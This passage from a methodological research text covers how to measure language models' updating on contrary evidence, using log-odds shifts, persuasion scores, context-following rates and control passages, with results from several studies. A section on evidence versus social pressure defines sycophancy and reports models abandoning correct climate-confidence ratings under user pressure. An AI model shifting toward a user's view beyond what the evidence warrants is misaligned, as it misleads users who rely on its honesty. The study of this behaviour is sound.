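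The log-odds shift has a direction, and it is the measure to compare with what Bayes' rule requires. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, define the same quantity for a model that receives a proposed answer from a user or a software tool. They point out that swapping the two answers changes only the shift's sign, and that shifts add up. The shift of Sydney against Canberra plus the shift of Canberra against Melbourne equals the shift of Sydney against Melbourne, so a few pairwise shifts describe the change in a whole distribution. A researcher who measures only Sydney against Canberra can miss a large change, because the shift would be zero if a passage made the model abandon both for Melbourne in equal proportion.

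*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* adds up the log-odds shifts from successive pieces of evidence to measure how far each model has moved from its starting point. It uses decibans, which are ten times the base-ten logarithm of the odds, so the complete switch in the table would be 19 decibans. The model that moved most, Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, also had the worst Brier score, a measure of the error in its stated probabilities. Judging a shift therefore requires a standard for how far the model should have moved, because a larger shift is not always better.

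An ideal Bayesian would shift its log-odds by the same amount from every starting point, but real models may not. Kawada and Kellis gave nine instruct models proposed answers to arithmetic problems and found that each model's final log-odds equalled a fraction of its starting log-odds, between 0.20 and 0.65 depending on the model, plus an amount for the evidence. For a Bayesian, that fraction would be 1. Suppose the fraction is 0.4 and the evidence adds 3 nats. If a model starts with Canberra at 0.90, its log-odds against Canberra go from −2.20 to 2.12, a shift of 4.32. If it starts with Canberra at 0.99, they go from −4.60 to 1.16, a shift of 5.76. The shift is larger from the surer starting point, even though the model treats the evidence the same way in both cases. A comparison of two models should therefore report the starting log-odds next to the shifts, or use questions on which both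 models start in about the same place.

### Zero counts

If Sydney never appears among the replies to the first prompt, its estimated odds are zero and their logarithm is undefined. This will happen often with questions about capital cities. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before taking the ratio. With a constant of one half, counts of ten for Canberra and zero for Sydney become 10.5 and 0.5, and the log-odds of Sydney are −3.04.

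The choice of constant can affect the measure more than the replies do. Suppose the model answers Canberra ten times out of ten before the evidence, then Canberra three times and Sydney seven times after it.

| Constant added to each count | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.62 | 0.83 | 5.44 |
| 0.5 | −3.04 | 0.76 | 3.81 |
| 1 | −2.40 | 0.69 | 3.09 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the starting point, where the sample shows only that Sydney is fairly improbable. Smoothing also limits how large the measured shift can be. With ten replies per prompt and a constant of one half, the largest possible shift, from all Canberra to all Sydney, is 6.09 nats. With a hundred replies, the limit is 10.61 nats. A model that gave Sydney a probability of one in a million before the passage would look the same as one that gave it one in a hundred.

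Smoothing could bias a comparison of a model before and after preference tuning. If the tuned model answers Canberra every time and the base model occasionally answers Sydney, the smoothing constant will determine the tuned model's starting odds, while the base model's will rest on actual replies. Using the same constant for both models is necessary but does not solve the problem. Taking more samples and repeating the analysis with several constants would help.

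A researcher with access to token probabilities can avoid zeros. Kawada and Kellis add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a line such as "Answer: 137", with and without the evidence in the prompt. They do not normalise for length, and they compare only answers with the same number of tokens. However, this method measures only one wording of each answer. If the evidence makes the model more likely to reply in full sentences, the probability of the bare word "Canberra" will fall even if the model is just as likely to name Canberra.

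### Movement that the evidence did not cause

Two samples from the same distribution will usually differ. If a model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each and ignores the passage, the average total variation distance between ten replies sampled before the passage and ten sampled after it is 0.18. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the average is 0.10, and for a model that always gives the same answer it is zero. A base model that varies its answers would therefore appear to update more than a preference-tuned model that always gives the same one, even if the passage affected neither.

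Eikema and colleagues dealt with this by sampling twice from the same model with the same prompt. The distance between those two sets shows how much movement to expect from chance, and only movement beyond that counts as a change. Jensen–Shannon divergence needs the same check, because it also can't be negative. Log-odds shifts can be positive or negative, so averaging over many questions cancels most of the noise. For a single question, though, the noise is large. If ten replies split nine to one before the evidence and five to five after it, the smoothed shift is 1.85 with a standard error of about 1.07, so ten replies per prompt aren't enough to be confident that the model moved at all.

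Text unrelated to the question can also displace an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding that six models dropped their trained answer in more than 60% of cases after an unrelated passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film director. So the researcher should also sample replies to a prompt with a neutral passage of the same length as the evidence. Li and colleagues used a short description of a town library for this in their coin experiments. The effect of the evidence is then the difference between the replies with the evidence and the replies with the neutral passage.

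Li and colleagues also found that the size of an update can depend on the form of the question. They showed models a record of 64 coin tosses and measured how closely the answers followed the proportion of heads, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When Llama-3.1-8B simply continued the sequence, its probability for the next toss scored 0.74. When the three smallest models estimated how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, their estimates scored only 0.02 to 0.32. A researcher who had asked only for estimates would have concluded that the record barely affected these models. The wording of the question therefore has to stay the same before and after the evidence and across the models being compared, and a result from one form of question may not hold for another.

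### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

The persuasion score from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, on which later work often builds, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the answers with a context from the answers without it, where a context is any text that comes before the question:

persuasion = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The score is zero if the context changes nothing, 0.51 nats for the move from nine and one to an even split, and 1.76 nats for the complete switch to one and nine. Like total variation, it doesn't measure the direction of the change, so both moves away from an even split score 0.368. It is infinite if the context produces an answer that previously had zero probability, so probabilities estimated from counts need smoothing.

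The susceptibility score is defined for a question, not for a single context. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts that might precede the question, and it equals the entropy of the averaged answer distribution minus the average entropy within each context. Suppose two contexts are equally likely. One names Sydney and leads to one Canberra answer and nine Sydney answers, and the other names Canberra and leads to the reverse. The average of the two distributions is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each context alone leaves an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the susceptibility is 0.368 nats. Entropy works here because the contexts favor different answers, so their effects show up as spread in the average. A single passage has no such average, so the argument against entropy above still applies to it.

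In this formal definition, the baseline is the average over contexts. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the baseline as the answers without any context. An experiment on updating needs this second version.

The original experiments covered 122 types of question, with 600 contexts for each, on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For at least 95% of the open-ended question types, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than ones that did not. For 73 of the 122 types, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were less susceptible to context when the subject would have appeared in its training data than when it was invented. But a high persuasion score did not always mean that the model had adopted the context's answer. Contexts whose answers it adopted had significantly higher scores than other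 contexts for only 59% of open-ended types and 34% of yes-or-no types. The experiments also used next-token probabilities in place of full answers. This method cannot distinguish between answers that start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" probably would, and it counts a change from "Canberra" to "The" as persuasion.

Nguyen and colleagues' targeted persuasion score measures how far a context moves a model's answers towards or away from a chosen target. It takes the answers' distance from the target without the context and subtracts their distance with it. In the simplest version, this is the change in the target's probability. If the target is Sydney, going from nine Canberra answers and one Sydney answer to the reverse scores +0.8, going from the same start to an even split scores +0.4, and going from an even split back to that start scores −0.4. Other versions treat some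 answers as closer to the target than others. If the target is a film rating of 9, for example, a 7 is closer than a 3.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that recording only a model's most likely answer can miss effects of the evidence. They gave Qwen2.5 models ten reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The version of their score that accounts for the distance between ratings showed that the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but the most likely rating showed no such pattern. The score requires a finite list of possible answers, so for open-ended questions they suggest clustering replies by meaning, as joint clustering does.

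### The context-following rate

Many experiments report a simpler measure, the context-following rate. It is the share of replies that give the prompt's answer, counting only replies that give either that answer or the model's stored one. If a model answers Sydney seven times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once after the passage, its context-following rate is 7/9, or 78%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* uses the complement of this rate, which it calls the memorization ratio.

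The rate is easy to compute and works with models that return only text, but it ignores replies that give neither answer. Two Sydney replies, two Canberra replies and six refusals give the same 50% as five Sydney replies and five Canberra replies. Pandere and colleagues found that instruct models gave neither answer more often than base models, and for Gemma-3-4B the count rose from 0 to 48 out of 870. The number of "neither" replies should therefore always appear next to the rate.

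It also covers only the replies after the evidence. If a model answers Sydney half the time both before and after seeing the passage, its rate is 50% even though it hasn't updated. Experimenters usually avoid this by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly without the passage, but they may then keep a question because of a single correct reply.

Finally, the rate can reach its maximum even when models differ in how far they update. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that four of five models followed a single passage 97% to 100% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer, and 94% to 99% when they had been sure. One model might have moved just far enough to prefer the passage's answer and another much further, and the rate would be the same. When the evidence is less overwhelming, the rate can agree well with finer measures. Pandere and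 colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers directly and got results within 2.6 percentage points of those based on the most likely answer.

### DYNAMICQA

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, carried out the closest thing to an experiment on updating with semantic entropy. They wanted to know whether models are easier to persuade on questions where their own answers vary. Their dataset has 5,689 questions:

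- 2,500 are about static facts, which no one had edited on Wikidata, a public database of facts.
- 2,495 are about temporal facts, which people had edited more than once.
- 694 are about disputable facts, which came from edits that Wikipedia users had made and reversed in controversial articles.

Each question has two contexts, which makes 11,378 test cases. For static and temporal facts, one context is a Wikipedia extract that contains the recorded answer, and the other is the same extract with a similar name replacing that answer. For disputable facts, the contexts are the two competing versions of the text. Marjanović and colleagues tested three instruct models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2. They sampled ten replies with the context and ten without it, and also compared the most likely reply to each prompt to see whether the answer had changed.

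They counted a model as persuaded if it gave the context's answer only when it was shown the context. They counted it as stubborn if it gave the same answer with and without the context, and that answer differed from the context's.

| Facts | Model | Persuaded | Stubborn | Entropy without context | Entropy with context | Coherent persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Llama-2 | 78.4% | 6.2% | 17.71 | 15.57 | 6.87 |
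| Static | Mistral | 70.5% | 5.4% | 11.49 | 11.76 | 5.86 |
| Static | Qwen2 | 61.5% | 6.9% | 10.43 | 10.59 | 4.16 |
| Temporal | Llama-2 | 61.0% | 9.4% | 17.35 | 15.39 | 6.59 |
| Temporal | Mistral | 51.6% | 7.0% | 11.74 | 10.77 | 5.63 |
| Temporal | Qwen2 | 44.8% | 7.5% | 11.09 | 10.53 | 3.96 |
| Disputable | Llama-2 | 63.8% | 9.4% | 18.97 | 16.58 | 5.60 |
| Disputable | Mistral | 62.5% | 6.5% | 12.42 | 11.66 | 4.11 |
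| Disputable | Qwen2 | 59.5% | 7.4% | 10.40 | 10.96 | 3.40 |

Every model was persuaded most often on static facts. In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025), one of the dataset's creators, calls this counter-intuitive, since a model should have learned unchanging facts most consistently. But without a context, the three models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so in most cases the context was probably replacing a guess. This may explain the result, and it makes the persuaded shares a poor measure of how models treat evidence against something they know.

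The entropy columns confirm that a change in entropy is a poor measure of updating. Entropy fell in six of the nine rows and rose in three. On static facts, Mistral was persuaded 70.5% of the time, but its average entropy rose by only 0.26.

These entropies are also on a different scale from those in the Canberra examples. Counting ten replies gives at most 2.30 nats, while every value in the table is above 10. Marjanović and colleagues took a plain average of −ln p over the clusters, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, but used the raw probabilities of the sampled replies without making them add up to one. With that formula, ten replies that all mean Canberra and have a combined probability of 0.01 get an entropy of 4.61, where counting would give zero. The values therefore depend a lot on how long and predictable the wordings are, as well as on how much the answers vary in meaning.

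Marjanović and colleagues devised the coherent persuasion score to measure the size of each update. They clustered the replies given with the context separately from those given without it. Within each cluster, they averaged the model's next-token distributions over all the tokens in the replies. They then computed the KL divergence between these averaged distributions for every pair of clusters, one from each set, and took the mean as the score.

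Any such score should be zero when the context changes nothing. Suppose the model answers either Canberra or Sydney, with the same probabilities and wordings in both sets of answers. Of the four pairs of clusters, Canberra with Canberra and Sydney with Sydney have a divergence of zero. But the score also includes Canberra with Sydney and Sydney with Canberra, which have a nonzero divergence if the two answers lead to different tokens, so the score is not zero even though nothing changed.

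For example, suppose the model writes each name as two tokens, "Can" + "berra" and "Syd" + "ney", and gives the second token a probability of 0.98 for the expected ending and 0.02 for the other city's ending. Both clusters have the same distribution for the first token, so they differ only in the second. Each mixed pair then has a divergence of 1.87 nats, and the average over all four pairs is 0.93. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the log-odds shift are all zero. If the context instead reversed the probabilities of the two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the coherent persuasion score would be 1.81, but about half of that would appear even if the context changed nothing.

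The false part of the score tends to grow with the number of meanings. If both sets contain the same single cluster, there are no mixed pairs, but if both contain the same five clusters, 20 of the 25 pairs are mixed. The average also gives every cluster equal weight, so a stray reply counts as much as nine that agree. A model could therefore appear easier to persuade simply because its answers vary.

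For Llama-2 on temporal facts, the correlation between the model's semantic entropy without the context and its coherent persuasion score was 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The score's correlation with the number of edits to a fact was −0.27, and with the popularity of the fact's subject it was 0.10. For the other two models, the correlation with entropy was sometimes stronger, but its sign differed between them. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy does not reliably predict whether a model will use a context.

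Given the problems with both quantities, a correlation of 0.003 is weak evidence that the variety of a model's answers has no bearing on how far it updates. But even with perfect measurements, we should expect entropy to be a poor predictor, because it does not show whether the model already favoured the answer that the evidence supports. A model that gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1 has the same entropy as one that gives Canberra 0.1 and Sydney 0.9. A passage that supports Sydney with a likelihood ratio of twenty should raise Sydney's probability by 59 points in the first model and by 9 points in the second.

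### What semantic entropy adds

Entropy helps show where a model ended up, although it does not measure how far the model moved. Suppose a model answers Canberra nine times and Sydney once, then answers Canberra only once after reading the passage. The other nine replies might all be Sydney, which would be a switch, or they might be split evenly among Sydney, Melbourne and "I don't know", which would be a hedge. Total variation is 0.8 in both cases, but semantic entropy after the evidence is 0.325 nats for the switch and 1.314 for the hedge.

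The distinction matters even with only two possible answers when a researcher averages over questions. Suppose a model always gives the original answer to each of a hundred questions without evidence. The evidence might make it switch completely on fifty questions and have no effect on the rest, or it might move the model to an even split between the two answers on all hundred. The average total variation is 0.5 and the average context-following rate is 50% in both cases, but the average entropy after the evidence is zero in the first case and 0.693 nats in the second. If preference tuning turned the second pattern into the first, measures of average movement would not change, even though the model would behave very differently on any given question.

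Hedging here means variety across repeated samples, not cautious language. A model that replies "It's probably Sydney" ten times has zero entropy. Researchers also can't use the wording as a substitute for sampling. Eikema and colleagues scored how well the confidence expressed in a model's wording matched the consistency of its answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. With an ordinary prompt, the three instruct models they tested scored 0.52 or 0.53.

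## How to choose the questions and write the contrary evidence

If a model changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney after reading a passage, it has updated on contrary evidence only if it favoured Canberra beforehand and the content of the passage caused the change. A researcher therefore has to choose the questions carefully to establish the starting answer, and compare the passage with several other texts to establish the cause.

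### The answer without evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, developed a procedure that later experiments often follow in part. They asked eight models questions without any documents and had each model write a background text to support its answer. They dropped a question if the model responded that it couldn't answer, but kept wrong answers, because those can also be hard to change. Then they showed each model its own text and asked again, dropping the question if the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Llama2-70B changed 2.3% of its answers and Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%.

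The check matters because a model with no answer of its own has none to revise. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models one-line false claims, each followed by a question. Without the claim, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. They readily repeated the claim when given it, but we can learn little from that about how they respond to evidence against an answer they already have.

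*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared questions about events before and after the models' training data ended. When a passage gave a false answer, o4-mini adopted it for 33.9% of the older events and 80.5% of the newer ones, and GPT-5.1 did so for 42.7% and 92.0%. The two sets of events also differ in subject and difficulty, but gaps this large suggest that an average over both known and unknown facts would be hard to interpret.

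Lai and Huang counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly once. A single reply can't distinguish a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 from one that gives it 0.99. Taking more replies solves this, but using the same replies to select questions and to measure the starting point can make a model appear to update when it hasn't. For example, a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 will give that answer in all ten replies 35% of the time. If the question is selected because of those replies, the measured starting share is 1.0, but the expected share in the next ten replies is 0.9 even if the passage has no effect. Measuring the starting share with fresh replies after selection avoids this error.

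Including several levels of prior strength is also better than keeping only the surest answers. A researcher might choose questions whose original answers have probabilities of about 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. Researchers often use popularity as a substitute for measuring prior strength, on the theory that models learn often-mentioned facts more firmly. But when Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on capital cities, models clearly kept to their own answer more for often-mentioned countries in only 17 of 31 cases, and the relation disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The model's initial probability for its answer is a more direct measure.

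### Settled, changing and disputed facts

The three kinds of fact in DYNAMICQA (settled, changing and disputed) need separate treatment, partly because their starting odds differ. Marjanović and colleagues found that, before seeing a passage, Llama-2 gave the passage's answer a lower probability on changing and disputed questions than on settled ones. The same shift in log-odds would therefore have flipped fewer answers on changing and disputed questions, so their lower persuasion rates don't show that the model gave the passages less weight.

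What counts as a good response also depends on the kind of question. If a passage names a new prime minister, the model should judge whether the passage is newer than its training data, which it can't do without a date. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added explicit dates to the statements in one group of its items about changing facts. For conflicts between political or social viewpoints, it looked for a summary that covered every side, because no single answer was correct. A researcher can still measure a log-odds shift on a disputed question, but can't classify it as an error or a correction.

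### What the control texts rule out

Unrelated text can make a model more or less likely to follow a claim in its prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false claim about a capital and the question. With 128 tokens of this filler, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that followed the claim rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the share, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models.

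Length complicates the comparison between a bare assertion and a passage with reasons. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-line assertion with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the passage more often than the assertion, by a median of 19 points. For Pythia, length alone might explain much of the increase. A fair comparison would pad the bare assertion with unrelated text to the same length as the passage.

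Making the unrelated text as long as the evidence takes some care. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a test of models on Bangladeshi law, first used irrelevant text about a quarter as long as the retrieved law, then rebuilt the control with a median length of 2,000 characters, compared with 2,002 for the retrieved text.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions, commonsense reasoning and moral judgements, with one of the fullest sets of controls. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while a true one raised it. Filler, unrelated true text and false text written for another question changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except for one change of 19 points. In these tests, the damage came mainly from false content about the question.

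Each of the other conditions addresses a different explanation:

- **Text on the same subject that doesn't contain the answer.** If this moves the model as much as the contrary passage does, mentioning Australia or its government may be enough to unsettle the answer.
- **Supporting text.** A passage for Canberra should make Canberra more probable. If it makes the answers more varied, the model may be reacting to any passage about capitals. This works only if Canberra starts low enough to rise.
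- **True corrections.** These are contrary passages that give the right answer to a question the model gets wrong. Without them, a model that ignores all documents would look admirably resistant to falsehood.

The instruction around the passage must also stay the same. In their ordinary prompt, Lai and Huang told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed. In another, they asked models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then to answer from it or abstain. The checking prompt raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers about older events from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained.

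Lai and Huang suspected that the problem was the instruction to answer from the passage. They tested this on 902 newer events with a prompt that gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check, and the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers rose from 82.3% to 97.3%. A model may therefore follow a passage because it was instructed to, rather than because of the evidence. An experiment on updating should use an instruction that doesn't favour either the passage or the model's own knowledge.

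### Writing a passage that supports the intended answer

Early experiments made contrary evidence by swapping names. In an example from Xie and colleagues, London replaces Washington, D.C., so the evidence describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. Models tended to keep their own answer when they saw such text, and leftover clues like the monument's name may be one reason.

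Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the wrong answer, and these were far more effective than swapped names. Given two such passages and none supporting the original answer, ChatGPT kept its original answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. A researcher who had used only swapped names might have concluded that these models rarely change their answers, when the problem was poor evidence.

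Generated passages can also fail to support the answer they were written for. Xie and colleagues checked for this with an entailment model, which was 99% accurate in a manual review of 200 cases. Becker and colleagues had two language models check whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Only 26.9% of the passages for factual questions and 37.3% of those for moral judgements passed both tests. On the two tasks with two possible answers, the passages that passed lowered accuracy three to seven times as much as the others.

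A passage can mention Sydney without supporting it as the answer, so searching for the name isn't enough to check the passage. Yang and colleagues checked a larger share of items where an edit was more likely to have changed the correct answer. Two people relabelled every item in which an edit might have changed it. They reviewed 30% of the items where edits rarely did so and 10% of the unedited items.

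Writing style may matter less. Becker and colleagues rewrote each false claim in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda, and no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third. But invented conflicts can differ from what a search engine returns. Augenstein reports that in DRUID, a dataset of real documents for checking claims, direct conflicts were rare and models were less likely to move away from the text than in synthetic tests. Synthetic passages give the experimenter control, but the effects measured with them may not be the same size in real searches.

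### Amount and order

Xie and colleagues also mixed passages supporting a model's original answer with passages against it. The table gives the percentage of replies that kept the original answer, excluding replies of "uncertain".

| Passages for and against the original answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
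| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

The models responded to the balance of evidence. The table doesn't establish that their preference for the original answer is confirmation bias, as Xie and colleagues interpret it. If there is one passage on each side and the two are equally strong, they cancel out under Bayes' rule, so a model that began with a strong preference for its original answer should keep that preference. The increase in preference when there are two passages on each side is harder to justify, since those should cancel out as well.

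The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B kept its original answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage did. ChatGPT had a slight bias the other way, towards the first passage. An experiment with more than one passage should therefore use every order equally often.

### Kinds of evidence and three measures of confidence

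Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared a wider range of evidence. They took questions with supporting text from science, trivia and mathematics datasets and altered the text in several ways. They measured confidence by asking GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to state it, by using the probabilities of the answer tokens, and by sampling repeatedly. These are the results for the science questions with stated confidence:

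| Text in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Original supporting text | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| About half of that text | 0.928 | 0.770 | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| Original plus contradictions of half of it | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
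| Text for another science question | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.880 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell more with text for another question than with conflicting text. If only the conflicting text had been tested, the whole fall in accuracy would have looked like an effect of contrary evidence. When Kim and colleagues used text from a different field, such as mathematics for a science question, the results were closer to those without any text. The unrelated control should therefore probably come from a distant subject.

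The confidence figures are hard to interpret as updates because they measure confidence in whichever answer the model gives after reading the text, which may differ from its original answer. Like semantic entropy, they can stay the same even when the model switches completely from Canberra to Sydney. The conflicting texts also didn't all support one particular wrong answer, so they wouldn't suit a log-odds measure.

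In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used texts that all supported the right answer but varied in quality. They compared a reputable source with an anonymous post, a detailed account with a general one, recent findings with older ones, and a controlled experiment with a witness's observation. Stronger evidence raised both stated confidence (p = 0.015) and confidence from sampling (p = 0.038), but not confidence from token probabilities. Whether a model appears to respond to the quality of evidence can therefore depend on how confidence is measured.

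### Who says it and how good the study is

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) separately varied the source of an opposing claim and the kind of study behind it. Four models first rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Four claims were clearly false, four overstated something real, and four were reasonable but too absolute. Each model then saw an opposing claim with one of four sources (an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor or the World Health Organization) and one of four kinds of study, from a pilot with 24 people to a replicated randomised trial with 8,200. Qi and Lerman sampled ten ratings for each of the 16 combinations and used the most common rating.

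Crossing the two factors is a good design, because it allows a researcher to see whether a famous source makes up for a weak study. The score, however, obscures the result:

score = points moved towards the opposing claim / (source level × study level).

A two-point move scores 2.0 for a Reddit user with a pilot study, but 0.125 for the World Health Organization with a large trial. If a model moved equally far in all 16 combinations, the weakest would contribute 23% of the average score and the strongest 1.4%. Qi and Lerman conclude from average scores of 0.02 to 0.26 that the models were nearly immune to clearly false claims. But the raw shifts, before the division, are more informative, because they show that the models moved one to two points towards those claims when the source was the World Health Organization.

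The trial template is also ambiguous. It reports "a direct causal link" between, say, stretching and athletic performance without giving the direction, so it fits the original claim as well as the opposing one. Only the sentence stating the opposing claim shows which one the study supports. Each model wrote its own opposing claims, so differences between models partly reflect differences in the texts. The second prompt also reminded the model of its earlier rating and reasons, and no condition tested the effect of that reminder alone. For a comparison before and after preference tuning, both models should read the same passages, written in advance by someone else.

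### Evidence and social pressure

Evidence gives a reason to think an answer is true. Social pressure, such as a confident assertion, a complaint or "Are you sure?", conveys what a user believes or wants. The two overlap because a user's opinion can be evidence. For example, a pharmacist is more likely to doubt a model's answer about a drug if the answer is wrong, so their doubt is evidence against it.

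A model is sycophantic when it moves towards what a user says or wants because the user said it, and by more than the statement justifies as evidence. In log-odds, sycophancy is the shift after the user's statement minus the logarithm of that statement's likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is rarely known, but a researcher can compare this shift with the shift when the same opinion is attributed to someone else who is equally well informed. Suppose the opinion that Australia's capital is Sydney shifts the log-odds by 0.4 nats when it comes from an equally informed stranger and by 1.5 nats when it comes from the user. The difference of 1.1 nats is a measure of sycophancy.

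In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed and added pressure. They took 770 claims from US climate assessments, whose authors had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. They asked 19 instruct models to choose the rating, with up to three kinds of supporting material: a summary of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and the assessment authors' explanation of their confidence. In the pressure conditions, the user stated a wrong rating, questioned the correct one, or said that researchers disagreed with the correct one. The wrong rating was always the end of the scale farther from the correct one.

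With only the claim in the prompt, Mistral-7B chose the right rating 52.9% of the time. When the user cited researchers who disagreed, this fell to 4.3%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted to the researchers (31.8% to 28.3%), but dropped to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating, so one kind of pressure can't stand in for the rest. Adding evidence helped some models and not others:

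| Material in the prompt, with researchers cited against the rating | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 7.4% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| + summary of the evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| + research gaps | 35.8% | 29.2% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| + explanation of confidence | 58.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

The last row probably overstates what evidence can do, because the explanation of confidence usually contains the words of the correct rating, which a model could copy. The accuracy figures also need care because "high" was the right rating for 53.9% of claims, so a model that always chose it would have matched the score Mistral got without pressure. Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% with and without the researchers, which may mean only that it nearly always gave the same rating.

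The reversals are large enough to show that a user's message can outweigh a page of evidence, but not how much of the movement was sycophancy as defined here. Koneru and colleagues count any shift towards the user's wrong rating, but a report that several researchers disagree is some evidence. Their pressure messages also end with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that complied might have been following an instruction. They tested only instruct models, so the results can't show whether preference tuning was responsible.

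A cleaner test would drop that instruction, use several wordings, and make the user right on half the questions so that agreeing would not always be a mistake. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares 12 separately written pressure messages with a standard contradiction on the same 100 questions. It also compares false claims stated as fact with similar claims in quotations marked as unverified, though that marking also warns the model.

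### A sample item

The question in every condition is "What is the capital of Australia? Answer with the name of the city only." The longer texts all have 25 words.

| Condition | Text before the question | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | |
| Unrelated | Basalt is a dark volcanic rock. It forms when lava cools quickly at the surface, and builders use crushed basalt in roads, railways and concrete. | No text |
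| Same subject, no answer | Australia is a federation of six states. Each state has a parliament, a premier and a supreme court, and its government runs the public schools. | Unrelated |
| Supporting | Canberra is the capital of Australia. The federal parliament sits there, and the High Court and most government departments have their headquarters in the city. | Same subject, no answer |
| Bare assertion | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | No text |
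| Padded assertion | Sydney is the capital of Australia. Basalt forms when lava cools quickly at the surface, and builders use crushed basalt in roads, railways and concrete. | Unrelated |
| Contrary, with reasons | Sydney is the capital of Australia. The federal parliament sits there, and the High Court and most government departments have their headquarters in the city. | Padded assertion |
| Another person's opinion | Someone online thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. | No text |
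| User's opinion | I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Another person's opinion |

The supporting and contrary passages differ only in the name of the city. Swapping the names is safe because the passage mentions no landmark or date that would identify the original city. To vary the strength of the evidence, a researcher could begin both passages with "An anonymous post states that" or "A government website states that".

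If a model answers Sydney when given no text, the Canberra passage becomes the contrary evidence, and it is a true correction. Current models will rarely make that mistake, so testing true corrections requires harder questions, with texts written in the same way. With 100 replies in each of the nine conditions, one question requires 900 replies per model, and 200 questions require 180,000. Each reply is only a word or two, so this is feasible with the small open models that most of these experiments use.

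## How far the evidence should have moved the model

A model that stops saying Canberra is Australia's capital after reading one anonymous post has updated a lot, and probably too much. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, gives the update that the evidence justified.

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 for Canberra. Evidence for Sydney divides those odds by its likelihood ratio.

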